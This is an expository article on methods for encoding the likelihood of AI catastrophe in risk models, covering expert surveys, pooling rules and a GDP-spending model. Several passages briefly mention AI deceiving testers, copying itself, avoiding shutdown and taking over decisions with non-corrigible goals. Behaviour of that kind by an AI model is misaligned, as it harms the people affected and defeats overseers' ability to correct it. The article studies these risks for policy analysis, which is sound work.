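# Imprecise probabilities and deep-uncertainty methods for encoding the likelihood of AI catastrophe

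## Why AI catastrophe has no agreed probability

An integrated risk model combines the likelihood of a catastrophe, the harm it would do and the cost of preventing it, sometimes for several kinds of catastrophe at once. Analysts use these models to estimate how much a society should spend on prevention and on which dangers. AI catastrophe, a fairly new addition to these models, is an event in which advanced AI causes death or loss of control on a global scale, through misuse by people or through misalignment (the AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend).

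The likelihood of an AI catastrophe is even harder to estimate than the harm and the cost. People who follow the subject call their guesses p(doom), short for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Nobody has a scientific method for finding that number, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out, and the guesses cover nearly the whole scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

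In a model that multiplies probability by harm, the expected loss is proportional to the guessed probability. In 2023, the median answer was 0.1% in one group of well-informed people and 25% in another. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the expected loss is $100 billion at 0.1% and $25 trillion at 25%.

### No record to count from

For most hazards, analysts start by counting past events. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of cyber intrusions, which happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics on them. AI catastrophe has never happened, and a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance were 20% a year, there would be about a 41% chance of four years passing without a catastrophe. Much of the worry also concerns systems more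 capable than those used so far.

The usual fallback is a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the new one that their frequency can stand in for its probability, but choosing the set is difficult. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects candidates from biology, on the reasoning that advanced AI would resemble a newly capable species arriving among weaker ones. They include the share of large animals that died out soon after humans reached them and the effect of invasive mammals on island birds. Estimates from this one family of comparisons range from 0 to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69% and their weighted geometric mean is 0.524%, so the choice of average alone changes the answer by a factor of about 13.

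A sceptic also need not accept the family. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the many species that went extinct after a more intelligent one arrived. Both are reasonable precedents, and no further fact about the past shows which one to use.

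Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100 as they would a forecast of tomorrow's rain, so it is hard to replace a derived probability with the judgment of whoever forecasts best. The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem in 2022, when it held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for domain experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in short-range forecasting contests). For the long-range questions it used a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which gave forecasters points for predicting other participants' answers. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that people who scored well gave lower estimates of risk. This might mean that better forecasters are less worried, but the superforecasters got their higher scores by guessing one another's views, and they are a small social group who talk to each other a lot.

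The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 short-range questions now have answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well on those 38, so this result gives no reason to prefer either group's view of 2100.

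Waiting a few years may not narrow the disagreement much either. Rosenberg and colleagues had their participants search for questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would discover dangerous abilities in an AI system, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

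### What the panels answered

That leaves informed judgement, which researchers continue to collect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues.

Two panels have reported since. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. MIT hosts the results. The second is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the May and June 2026 wave.

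| Source | Date and design | Event caused by AI | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar | June to October 2022; tournament with team discussion and written reasons | Human population falls below 5,000 | 2100 | Medians: superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | April to May 2023; eight weeks of structured debate, 22 people | Extinction or "unrecoverable collapse" | 2100 | Medians: sceptics 0.10%, concerned 25% (at the end, 0.12% and 20%) |
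| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023; one-off survey, 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None, or 100 years | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| Saeri and colleagues | September to November 2025; three-round Delphi study | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
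| Forecasting Research Institute | 19 May to 10 June 2026; recurring panel | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Expert medians: 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The estimates in the last column differ partly because they are for different events (see the "event" column). Rosenberg and colleagues count a collapse as unrecoverable only if world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Saeri and colleagues set a far lower threshold, which includes some events, such as a $100 billion loss, that would hardly be a global catastrophe. A panel's estimate of 21.5% by 2030 therefore doesn't contradict the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100.

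The tournament shows the same effect when the forecasters stay the same. The superforecasters' median probability was 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 and 2.13% for AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by then. The AI experts' medians were 3% and 12%. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a lower threshold, an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave it a 62% probability by 2050.

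Adding up the Delphi figures would also be a mistake. The experts judged 24 risks and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one would occur, and they expect the catastrophes to be correlated. Each expert rated only the risks in their own specialty, which may have raised the estimates.

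The wording of a question about AI risk affects the answers more than it should. Grace and colleagues put three versions of the extinction question to different random groups of respondents. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" was 5%, and it was also 5% when the question added a limit of 100 years. The median was 10% when the question specified that the same outcome resulted from human inability to control AI, although this narrower event cannot be more probable than the broad one. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' answers about existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and fell steeply when the question came with examples of very unlikely events.

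The 2026 panel's estimates show how much the probability depends on the speed of AI progress, which the older figures do not show. Its members gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. The expert median for 2100 is five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. The median for 2030 rises from 0.08% to 1%, more than twelvefold. Combining these answers into a single unconditional figure requires a probability of rapid progress, and experts disagree about that too.

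Forecasters still disagree widely when they all answer the same question. The 250-fold gap in the 2023 debate concerns one event and one horizon. It overstates the division among experts at large, because Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people who already disagreed strongly, and the concerned group was recruited through referrals from a funder's staff and the effective altruism community. But eight weeks of argument, in which each side learned to summarise the other's case well, only reduced the ratio to about 170. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of the larger tournament, with incentives to persuade, neither superforecasters nor specialists had materially shifted the other group's views.

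The two sides in the 2023 debate disagreed much less about the distant future. When asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned participants gave 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing, but anyone building a risk model with a horizon of 2100 still has to choose between their views.

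Estimates on the public forecasting platform Metaculus fall between those of the camps. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Metaculus users' mean estimate of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about three percentage points. This figure is not better evidence just because it lies between the others. Some critics, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, conclude that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy.

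### Chance and ignorance

Lohn uses a die to explain what is odd about these numbers. Someone has seen only three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank, and is asked how likely a star is on the next throw.

At least three answers are defensible. Only one face certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a confidence of 1/6 that a star will come up. One in three of the visible faces has a star, so a person who must name a probability could reasonably say 1/3, which assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Only two faces are certainly blank, so as many as four could have stars, which gives a star a plausibility of 4/6.

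The answers differ because the die involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, here which face lands upward. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, here about what is on the hidden faces. Inspecting the hidden faces would remove all of the epistemic uncertainty but leave the aleatory uncertainty unchanged. The true chance of a star is already 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on how many stars the hidden faces hold, but the player doesn't know which. Yet a player who answers 1/3 after seeing three faces gives the same number as one who has inspected all six and counted two stars. Someone deciding whether to bet, or whether to pay to look at the die first, would want to know which player gave the answer.

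Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes more from ignorance than from chance. Experiments can measure how often a model behaves in a certain way under test, which is a question about chance. In one set of tests that Lohn cites, AI models kept up a deception about 85% of the time. But experts do not know when a model would deceive people outside a test or how society would respond, and they have no series of repeated cases to learn from. Lohn expects more experiments to turn some of this ignorance into measurable chance, but thinks that most of this work has yet to be done.

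The player still knows that the die has six faces, that each is equally likely to land upward, and what counts as a star. Analysts of AI catastrophe face deep uncertainty, which means they do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of its outcomes. The tournament's teams argued over the model, including whether AI had any plausible means of killing people in remote places or any incentive to try. The value of outcomes is also unsettled. Saeri and colleagues used one severity scale for many kinds of harm and placed authoritarian lock-in on the same level as a million deaths, but they acknowledge that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million.

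### Five ways to proceed

An analyst who has to build the model anyway must either choose an encoding, which is the mathematical form a likelihood takes in the model, or find a way to do without one. The most familiar encoding is a single probability, or a single probability distribution over the uncertain quantities, like answering 1/3 for the die. An analyst who doesn't want to commit to one distribution can use a credal set, which contains every probability distribution consistent with the evidence, and run the model with all of them. For an uncertain quantity such as the number of deaths, the analyst can use a probability box, or p-box, which is a pair of cumulative distribution curves that bound the unknown true curve. A belief function lets the analyst give weight to a set of outcomes without dividing it among them, so for the die, half the weight can stay on "star or blank". Belief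 then measures the evidence for an event, and Plausibility measures the lack of evidence against it. Robust decision making doesn't need a likelihood to start with. The analyst runs each policy through many possible futures and looks for the conditions under which it fails.

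## Defining the event and the risk model it enters

Before choosing among these encodings, an analyst has to specify the event, the date by which it would happen and the policies in force until then. The analyst also has to know whether the risk model takes the event's likelihood as an input or produces it at the end of a chain of steps.

### The event

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, which leaves little room for dispute. It defines a global catastrophic risk more loosely, as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people, but two officials who agreed on every fact about the pandemic could still disagree about whether it set back civilisation. They would have the same trouble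 with a forecast about AI.

Scholars have proposed very different numerical thresholds for a global catastrophe. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) collects several. One requires the death of at least a quarter of the human population (now about 2 billion people). Another puts the minimum between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or between $1 billion and $1 trillion in damage. Baum and Barrett call these thresholds arbitrary and think it more meaningful to define a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. That definition may be closer to what people care about, but forecasters would struggle to agree on whether such an event had happened.

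The law with the loose definition also ordered a government assessment of these risks, which the research organisation RAND carried out. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) looked at four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability and the loss of human capabilities. They argue that deaths alone are a poor test, since an event that killed relatively few people could still bring down governments. Considering several kinds of harm works well for describing a danger, but anyone who wants a probability still has to set a threshold for what counts as a catastrophe.

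Suppose a survey asks superforecasters for the probability of "an AI catastrophe" by 2100 without defining the term. Half of them take it to mean extinction and answer 0.38%, and the other half take it to mean the death of more than 10% of humanity and answer 2.13% (the 2022 tournament's medians for those two events). The gap comes from the two definitions, not from any disagreement about AI, but an analyst who sees only the answers might enter a range of 0.38% to 2.13% in a risk model and call it uncertainty about AI. No discovery about AI would narrow that range. Averaging the two answers, keeping them as bounds or fitting a distribution to them wouldn't fix the problem either, so someone has to ask the forecasters again with the event defined.

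The event also has to match the harm that the model multiplies its probability by. Saeri and colleagues gave two examples of catastrophe, a million deaths and $100 billion in losses. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so a million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. If an analyst multiplies the panel's probability by $10 trillion, the model overstates the harm from every $100 billion accident by a factor of a hundred.

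### The horizon and the policies in force

A probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret without a time period. Willis and colleagues cite the mathematician Martin Hellman's estimate that large-scale nuclear war has about a 1% chance each year, which comes to about 54% by 2100. The two figures are equivalent because Hellman's annual chance stays the same. Few people think the annual risk of AI catastrophe is constant, so an analyst can't safely use simple arithmetic to convert a forecast for 2100 into one for a shorter period. It is better to ask experts about the period that the model covers.

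The policies matter because most of these models exist to compare policies. Baum and Barrett adapt a formula for the expected cost-effectiveness of an action *a*:

ECE(a) = X · (P₀ − P(a)) / C(a)

Here P₀ is the probability of global catastrophe without the action, P(a) is the probability with it, C(a) is the action's cost and X is the catastrophe's severity. X cancels out when an analyst compares two actions, so the analyst can rank ways to prevent the end of civilisation without deciding how bad it would be. But this works only if all events that count as catastrophes are about equally severe, and Baum and Barrett acknowledge that the formula ignores differences in severity. With a threshold of 10 million deaths, a programme that prevents events of that size would rank equally with one that prevents extinction if both reduced the probability of catastrophe by the same amount per dollar.

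The formula takes two probabilities, and an ordinary forecast may be neither of them. People asked how likely AI is to cause extinction by 2100 will allow for whatever laws, research and safety spending they expect. Their answer is too low to serve as P₀ if they expect governments to act, and it doesn't correspond to any particular action either. The Delphi panel avoided this problem by specifying that there would be no new measures.

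### An input, or the end of a chain

Baum and Barrett's formula takes its probabilities from elsewhere. Other models build the likelihood up from smaller steps. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner split it into four:

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within the period.
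- p₂ is the probability that this AI then takes over society's most important decisions.
- p₃ is the probability that an AI which has taken over has goals at odds with human flourishing.
- p₄ is the probability that an AI with good goals is non-corrigible, meaning that it would not correct those goals if they later turned out to be wrong.

Doom can come about through a takeover by an AI with bad goals, or through a takeover by an AI whose goals start out well and then go wrong:

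p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 0.5, the sum is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. If transformative AI is certain to arrive and the other three are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, the sum is about 20%. These two cases are interchangeable in a model that only counts deaths, but not in a model of economic growth, because in the first case there is an even chance that transformative AI never arrives and the economy carries on much as before. Growiec and Prettner are modelling growth, so they need the probability of each step as well as the total.

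Their values for the four steps are only illustrative, because they know of no expert estimates. They therefore ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove it, rather than trying to predict p(doom). They find that the planner would pay a great deal even if the risk were low, and might give up transformative AI if some risk of extinction always remained. This assumes that extra consumption eventually adds almost nothing to wellbeing. If wellbeing can rise without limit, explosive growth may be worth the risk, although the planner would still pay heavily to reduce it.

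Chains are also common in work on narrower events, where some of the steps can be measured. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the frequency with which someone starts a harmful sequence of events by the probability that the whole sequence succeeds and by the resulting harm. In an invented example, if 20 groups each attempt five cyberattacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed and each success does $50 million of damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubles the success rate, the expected damage rises to $200 million a year.

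Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval at each step. The experts start with attackers who use little or no AI, then estimate how much an AI model with given test scores would help. A computer draws repeatedly from these estimates to produce a distribution of annual damage. The method's most extensive trial so far has been in cyber offence. Murray and colleagues also intend it to cover biological weapons and loss of control, but not diffuse harms such as labour-market disruption.

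The steps in a chain often depend on one another. For example, a group that can break into a computer network can probably also steal from it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose modeling this dependence with a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it, and use phishing as their example. Analysts can revise the model as test results and reports of real incidents come in.

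It's less clear how far either method can be applied to a global catastrophe. The engineering techniques behind them come from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that for catastrophic AI risks, people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers that go into them. Breaking p(doom) into four parts may therefore leave an analyst with four disputed probabilities instead of one.

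A chain of probabilities can help locate a disagreement. One of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations reaches the superforecasters' 0.38% by giving transformative AI a probability (p₁) of 0.2 and each of the other steps 0.1. Making transformative AI certain raises the result only to 1.9%. To get anywhere near 20%, someone who held these views would need to change their mind about takeover or alignment, not just timelines.

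Willis and colleagues chose not to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, though they give frequencies for some other hazards. An asteroid large enough to devastate the whole world hits about once in 10 million years, and a volcanic supereruption happens about once in 15,000. They call the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and say that it depends on human decisions, among many other things. The evidence is so thin that they would have low confidence in any estimate, even one from a structured survey of experts. They also worry that listing six probabilities would hide how much the evidence differs between hazards. They describe how each catastrophe might unfold and what could interrupt it, which is a reasonable choice for a survey of hazards.

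Willis and colleagues see AI mainly as an amplifier of other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. This creates an accounting problem for integrated models. If terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills a billion people, the deaths could be classed under pandemics or under AI. Modelers who include both risks have to choose one category, or they will count the deaths twice.

### Jones's spending model

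A conventional cost-benefit model needs a value for the likelihood of catastrophe. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes that likelihood as an input and calculates what share of GDP to spend on reducing it. Jones starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly because people cut back their activity when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spending large sums to reduce the risk could therefore make sense even for people who care nothing about future generations.

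The model has one representative person, who divides an income y between consumption c and mitigation x for a period of T years. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or the danger passes for good. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV, where c + x = y

The first term is the wellbeing from consumption during the period. V is the value of the life that follows, β discounts it because it comes later, and the person enjoys it only if AI doesn't kill everyone. The best level of spending is where u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV, so that giving up a little more consumption would hurt as much as the extra chance of survival would help.

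The likelihood of catastrophe enters through the risk function:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · e^(−αNx)

With no mitigation, the risk is δ₀. Unlimited spending could remove only a share φ of it. The parameter α sets how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises, and N is the population. Because α is hard to judge intuitively, Jones asks what fraction ξ of the removable risk would disappear if the world spent a year's GDP on mitigation, and uses the answer to calculate αN = −T · ln(1 − ξ).

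| Parameter | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Probability of extinction with no mitigation | 1% |
| φ | Share of the risk that spending can remove | 0.5 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 0.5 |
| V/u′(y) | Value of remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 |
| T | Length of the period | 10 years |
| θ | How quickly extra consumption loses its value | 2 |
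| β | Discount factor | 0.99 per year |
| W_F | Value placed on future generations | 0 |

The 180 is $10 million divided by annual consumption of about $56,000, for someone aged 40 with 40 years to live. After ten years that person has 30 years left, which reduces the figure to 135, and discounting lowers it to about 122.

With these values, the optimum is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. This removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the probability of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The optimum falls to 8.3% if δ₀ is 0.5% and to zero if δ₀ is 0.1%, and it rises to 23.2% if δ₀ is 2%. Spending less than triples when δ₀ rises fourfold from 0.5% to 2%, because each further dollar removes less risk and comes out of a smaller budget.

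The other parameters matter about as much. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the optimum is 5.9%. If people today also care about one future generation as large as their own, it is 29.5%. Halving the value of life gives 8.3%, the same as halving the risk, because δ₀, φ and V enter the condition for the optimum only as a product. An error of a factor of two in the value of life therefore changes the optimum as much as the same error in the probability.

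The percentages need caution because the March 2025 calibration appears to mix two units of time. Jones sets the whole decade's income to 1 and a year's GDP to 0.1 when calculating what spending achieves, but measures the value of life in years of consumption. As a rough check, someone who pays 15.8% of their income for ten years gives up about 1.6 years' income to reduce their risk of death by a third of a percentage point. If a life is worth 122 years' consumption, that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years. Jones's introduction spreads the payment over 10 to 20 years and arrives at 5–10% of income a year, before allowing for how well the spending works. In matching units, optimal spending would be zero in the baseline and would rise above zero only when δ₀ passed about 2.4%.

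### The running case: three spending policies

The running case is an original calculation from Jones's formulas, not one of Jones's results. It keeps the published calibration so that it agrees with the optima above. That calibration makes it a poor guide to how much anyone should spend on AI safety, but it is adequate for comparing encodings, which only requires a model whose best policy changes with δ₀.

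A government can spend 0%, 5% or 15% of GDP. The loss from spending a share s, compared with a world that has no AI risk and no need for mitigation, is

L(s) = 1/(1 − s) − 1 + 122 · δ₀ · (0.5 + 0.5e^(−6.93s))

The terms before the 122 are the wellbeing lost through lower consumption, and they take this form because θ is 2. The rest is the expected loss from extinction, which is the value of life multiplied by the risk that remains after the spending. The 6.93 is αN, or 10 · ln 2. Losses are in years of consumption per person, following Jones's accounting.

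| δ₀ | Spend 0% | Spend 5% | Spend 15% | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0% |
| 0.38% | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 15% |
| 2% | 2.44 | 2.14 | 1.83 | 15% |
| 25% | 30.50 | 26.09 | 20.82 | 15% |

Each policy's loss is linear in δ₀. The loss is 122δ₀ with no spending, 0.053 + 104.1δ₀ with 5% spending, and 0.176 + 82.6δ₀ with 15% spending. A policy that spends more has a higher loss when δ₀ is zero, but its loss rises more slowly as δ₀ increases. The probability at which it becomes better than a policy that spends less is called the switching point. Spending 5% becomes better than spending nothing when δ₀ reaches about 0.29%, and spending 15% becomes better than spending 5% when δ₀ reaches about 0.57%. Counting the cost of mitigation in all ten years would multiply both switching points by ten.

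Three estimates from the expert studies fall on different sides of these points and so lead to different policies: spending nothing at the sceptics' 0.1%, spending 5% at the superforecasters' 0.38% and spending 15% at the concerned group's 25%. The superforecasters' case is close, because spending 5% beats spending nothing by less than six days' consumption per person. The badly worded survey question would also have mattered here, because 0.38% and 2.13% lead to different policies even though the forecasters who gave them agree.

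None of these estimates is a value of δ₀, however. Jones's event is extinction, while the concerned group's 25% also covers unrecoverable collapse. δ₀ also assumes no mitigation. In Jones's baseline, a forecaster who expected the government to spend the optimal 15.8% would correctly put the risk at 0.67%. An analyst who then entered 0.67% as δ₀ would count the mitigation twice and conclude that the government should spend only about 11.5%.

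The time horizon makes the largest difference. The experts were forecasting to 2100, and Jones's period is about a decade. If the risk were the same every year, the concerned group's 25% would come to about 3.7% per decade and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.05%. The concerned group would still spend 15%, but the superforecasters, like the sceptics, would spend nothing. For the superforecasters' estimate to justify spending 5%, more than three-quarters of the risk up to 2100 would have to fall within the model's ten years.

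## Using one number or one probability distribution

To encode the likelihood of a catastrophe as one probability or one distribution, an analyst asks experts for estimates, pools them and enters the pooled estimate in a model. If the pooled estimate is a distribution, the analyst also has to propagate it, which means working out how uncertainty about the inputs carries through to the output.

In Murray and colleagues' work on AI-enabled cyberattacks, experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then revise them. The researchers then fit a Beta distribution to each probability estimate. Beta distributions can take many shapes but cover only values from 0 to 1, so they can't produce an impossible probability. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the researchers use a variant called the PERT distribution, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the lowest and highest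 values and m is the most likely one.

They propagate these distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. In each round, a computer picks one expert at random and draws every input from that expert's answers. This keeps each expert's answers together, which matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one step of an attack may well be pessimistic about the next. Each expert supplies an equal share of the draws, so the pooled probability of any step is the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities.

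To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of them falsified, and the expert disputed all three. The same test would reveal little about estimates of AI catastrophe, because an expert who puts the probability at 0.1% would object just as strongly to a colleague's honest estimate of 25%. Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates the total damage when rare, extreme events cause much of it, and they recommend modeling those events separately.

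### How the pooling rule can decide the policy

Suppose an analyst treats the sceptics' 0.1%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the concerned group's 25% as estimates of δ₀, leaving aside the differences in event and horizon. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the three estimates divided by three, and the geometric mean is the cube root of their product. Many forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen) and convert the result back into a probability. The median is the middle estimate.

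| Pooling rule | Pooled δ₀ | Best policy | Pooled δ₀ if the sceptics say 0.001% | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.5% | 15% | 8.5% | 15% |
| Geometric mean | 0.98% | 15% | 0.21% | 0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.07% | 15% | 0.23% | 0% |
| Median | 0.38% | 5% | 0.38% | 5% |

With the original estimates, the median leads to a different policy from the means. If 8.5% is the right figure, a government that follows the median and spends 5% instead of 15% raises the expected loss by about 1.7 years of consumption per person.

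In the right-hand columns, the sceptics' estimates are a hundred times lower. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric means fall by more than three-quarters, and each of the three policies is now supported by at least one pooling rule. A single estimate of zero would make both geometric means zero, whatever the other estimates were.

The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, since the highest estimate dominates it. If an analyst split the remaining weight equally between the two lower estimates, a weight of only about 1.4% on the concerned group's 25% would make 15% the best policy, so the analyst could have to follow the group's recommendation even while thinking the group was almost certainly wrong.

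Anyone who wants to minimise expected loss should use the arithmetic mean if the estimates describe possible worlds. Suppose there are 3,000 worlds, and the risk is 0.1% in 1,000 of them, 0.38% in another 1,000 and 25% in the rest. On average, about 255 worlds (8.5%) would suffer a catastrophe. An analyst using the geometric mean would expect about 29.

The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that each expert may have seen only part of the evidence. A very low estimate may then come from someone who knows something the others don't, and the arithmetic mean nearly ignores it. Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 questions about geopolitics, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. But when all the estimates lie between 10% and 90%, the rules usually differ by no more than about three percentage points.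 Nobody has tested these rules on century-long forecasts that differ by a factor of 250.

The geometric mean of odds also has a property called external Bayesianity. If all the experts agree that new evidence doubles the odds of catastrophe, updating each estimate before pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 13.7% and pooling first gives 15.7%. This difference is a weaker objection to the arithmetic mean than it looks, because evidence that makes catastrophe more likely also favours the expert who thought it likely. The analyst should therefore give that expert more weight, which raises the 13.7% to 15.7%.

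The choice therefore depends on whether the estimates are rival accounts of the world or imperfect readings of the same evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. The estimates in the 2023 debate look more like rival accounts, because the two sides barely changed them after exchanging evidence. That favours the arithmetic mean, but it doesn't support weighting the estimates equally, since the organisers recruited people who disagreed.

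### A 1.6% estimate from 2022

In 2022, a philanthropic foundation called the Future Fund offered prizes for essays that would change its views on AI risk. Its central estimate of the chance of catastrophe, if advanced AI were built, was 15%, and it regarded a figure below 7% as a major change. One entrant argued that the chance was about 1.6%.

The entrant surveyed 42 people about six steps that would all have to happen for humanity to lose control of AI permanently. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. The entrant then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty gave 50% or more. The 1.6% was the geometric mean of the odds across all 5,000 simulations.

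The arithmetic mean of the same simulations was about 9.6%, which would not have been a major change for the foundation. The entrant had described the simulations as worlds we might be living in, so the mean is the right figure for calculating expected loss.

The simulations also drew each step's probability independently, which mixed different respondents' answers. Suppose one person gives each of the six steps a 10% chance and another gives each 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Drawing each step from either person at random reduces the mean to 2.6%, because most draws combine low answers to some steps with high answers to others. When the entrant kept each respondent's answers together, the survey's arithmetic mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, close to the original 18.7%. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing from one expert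 at a time. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave out such dependence.

The essay was right that a long chain of uncertain steps produces many low-risk results and a few very high-risk ones. This is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for deciding how much to spend today.

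### Why a distribution collapses to its mean

An analyst who is unsure about δ₀ can enter a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability. In the running case, this can change the best policy only if it changes the mean, even though it looks more honest than a single number.

To see why, write k(s) for the cost of spending a share s of GDP, and r(s) for the fraction of the risk that remains. If δ₀ has the value d, the loss is

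L(s, d) = k(s) + 122 · r(s) · d

The expected loss is the average of this over all possible values of d. Neither k(s) nor r(s) depends on d, so the average affects only the last factor:

E[L(s, δ₀)] = k(s) + 122 · r(s) · E[δ₀] = L(s, m), where m = E[δ₀]

Each policy's expected loss is the same as if δ₀ were certain to equal m, so the ranking of the policies depends only on m. For example, someone who has a one-in-ten chance of facing a 10% risk of death, and otherwise faces no risk, is as likely to die as someone who is certain to face a 1% risk.

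The distributions below all have a mean of 1%, and spending 15% is the best policy for each. With the Beta distribution, there is a 43% chance that δ₀ is below 0.57%, which would make 15% too much, but the government should still spend it.

| Distribution of δ₀ | Chance that δ₀ is above 5% | Value of learning δ₀ before choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% | 0% | Nothing |
| Uniform from 0 to 2% | 0% | 8 days of consumption |
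| Beta with parameters 1 and 99 | 0.6% | 13 days |
| 10% with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 10% | 58 days |

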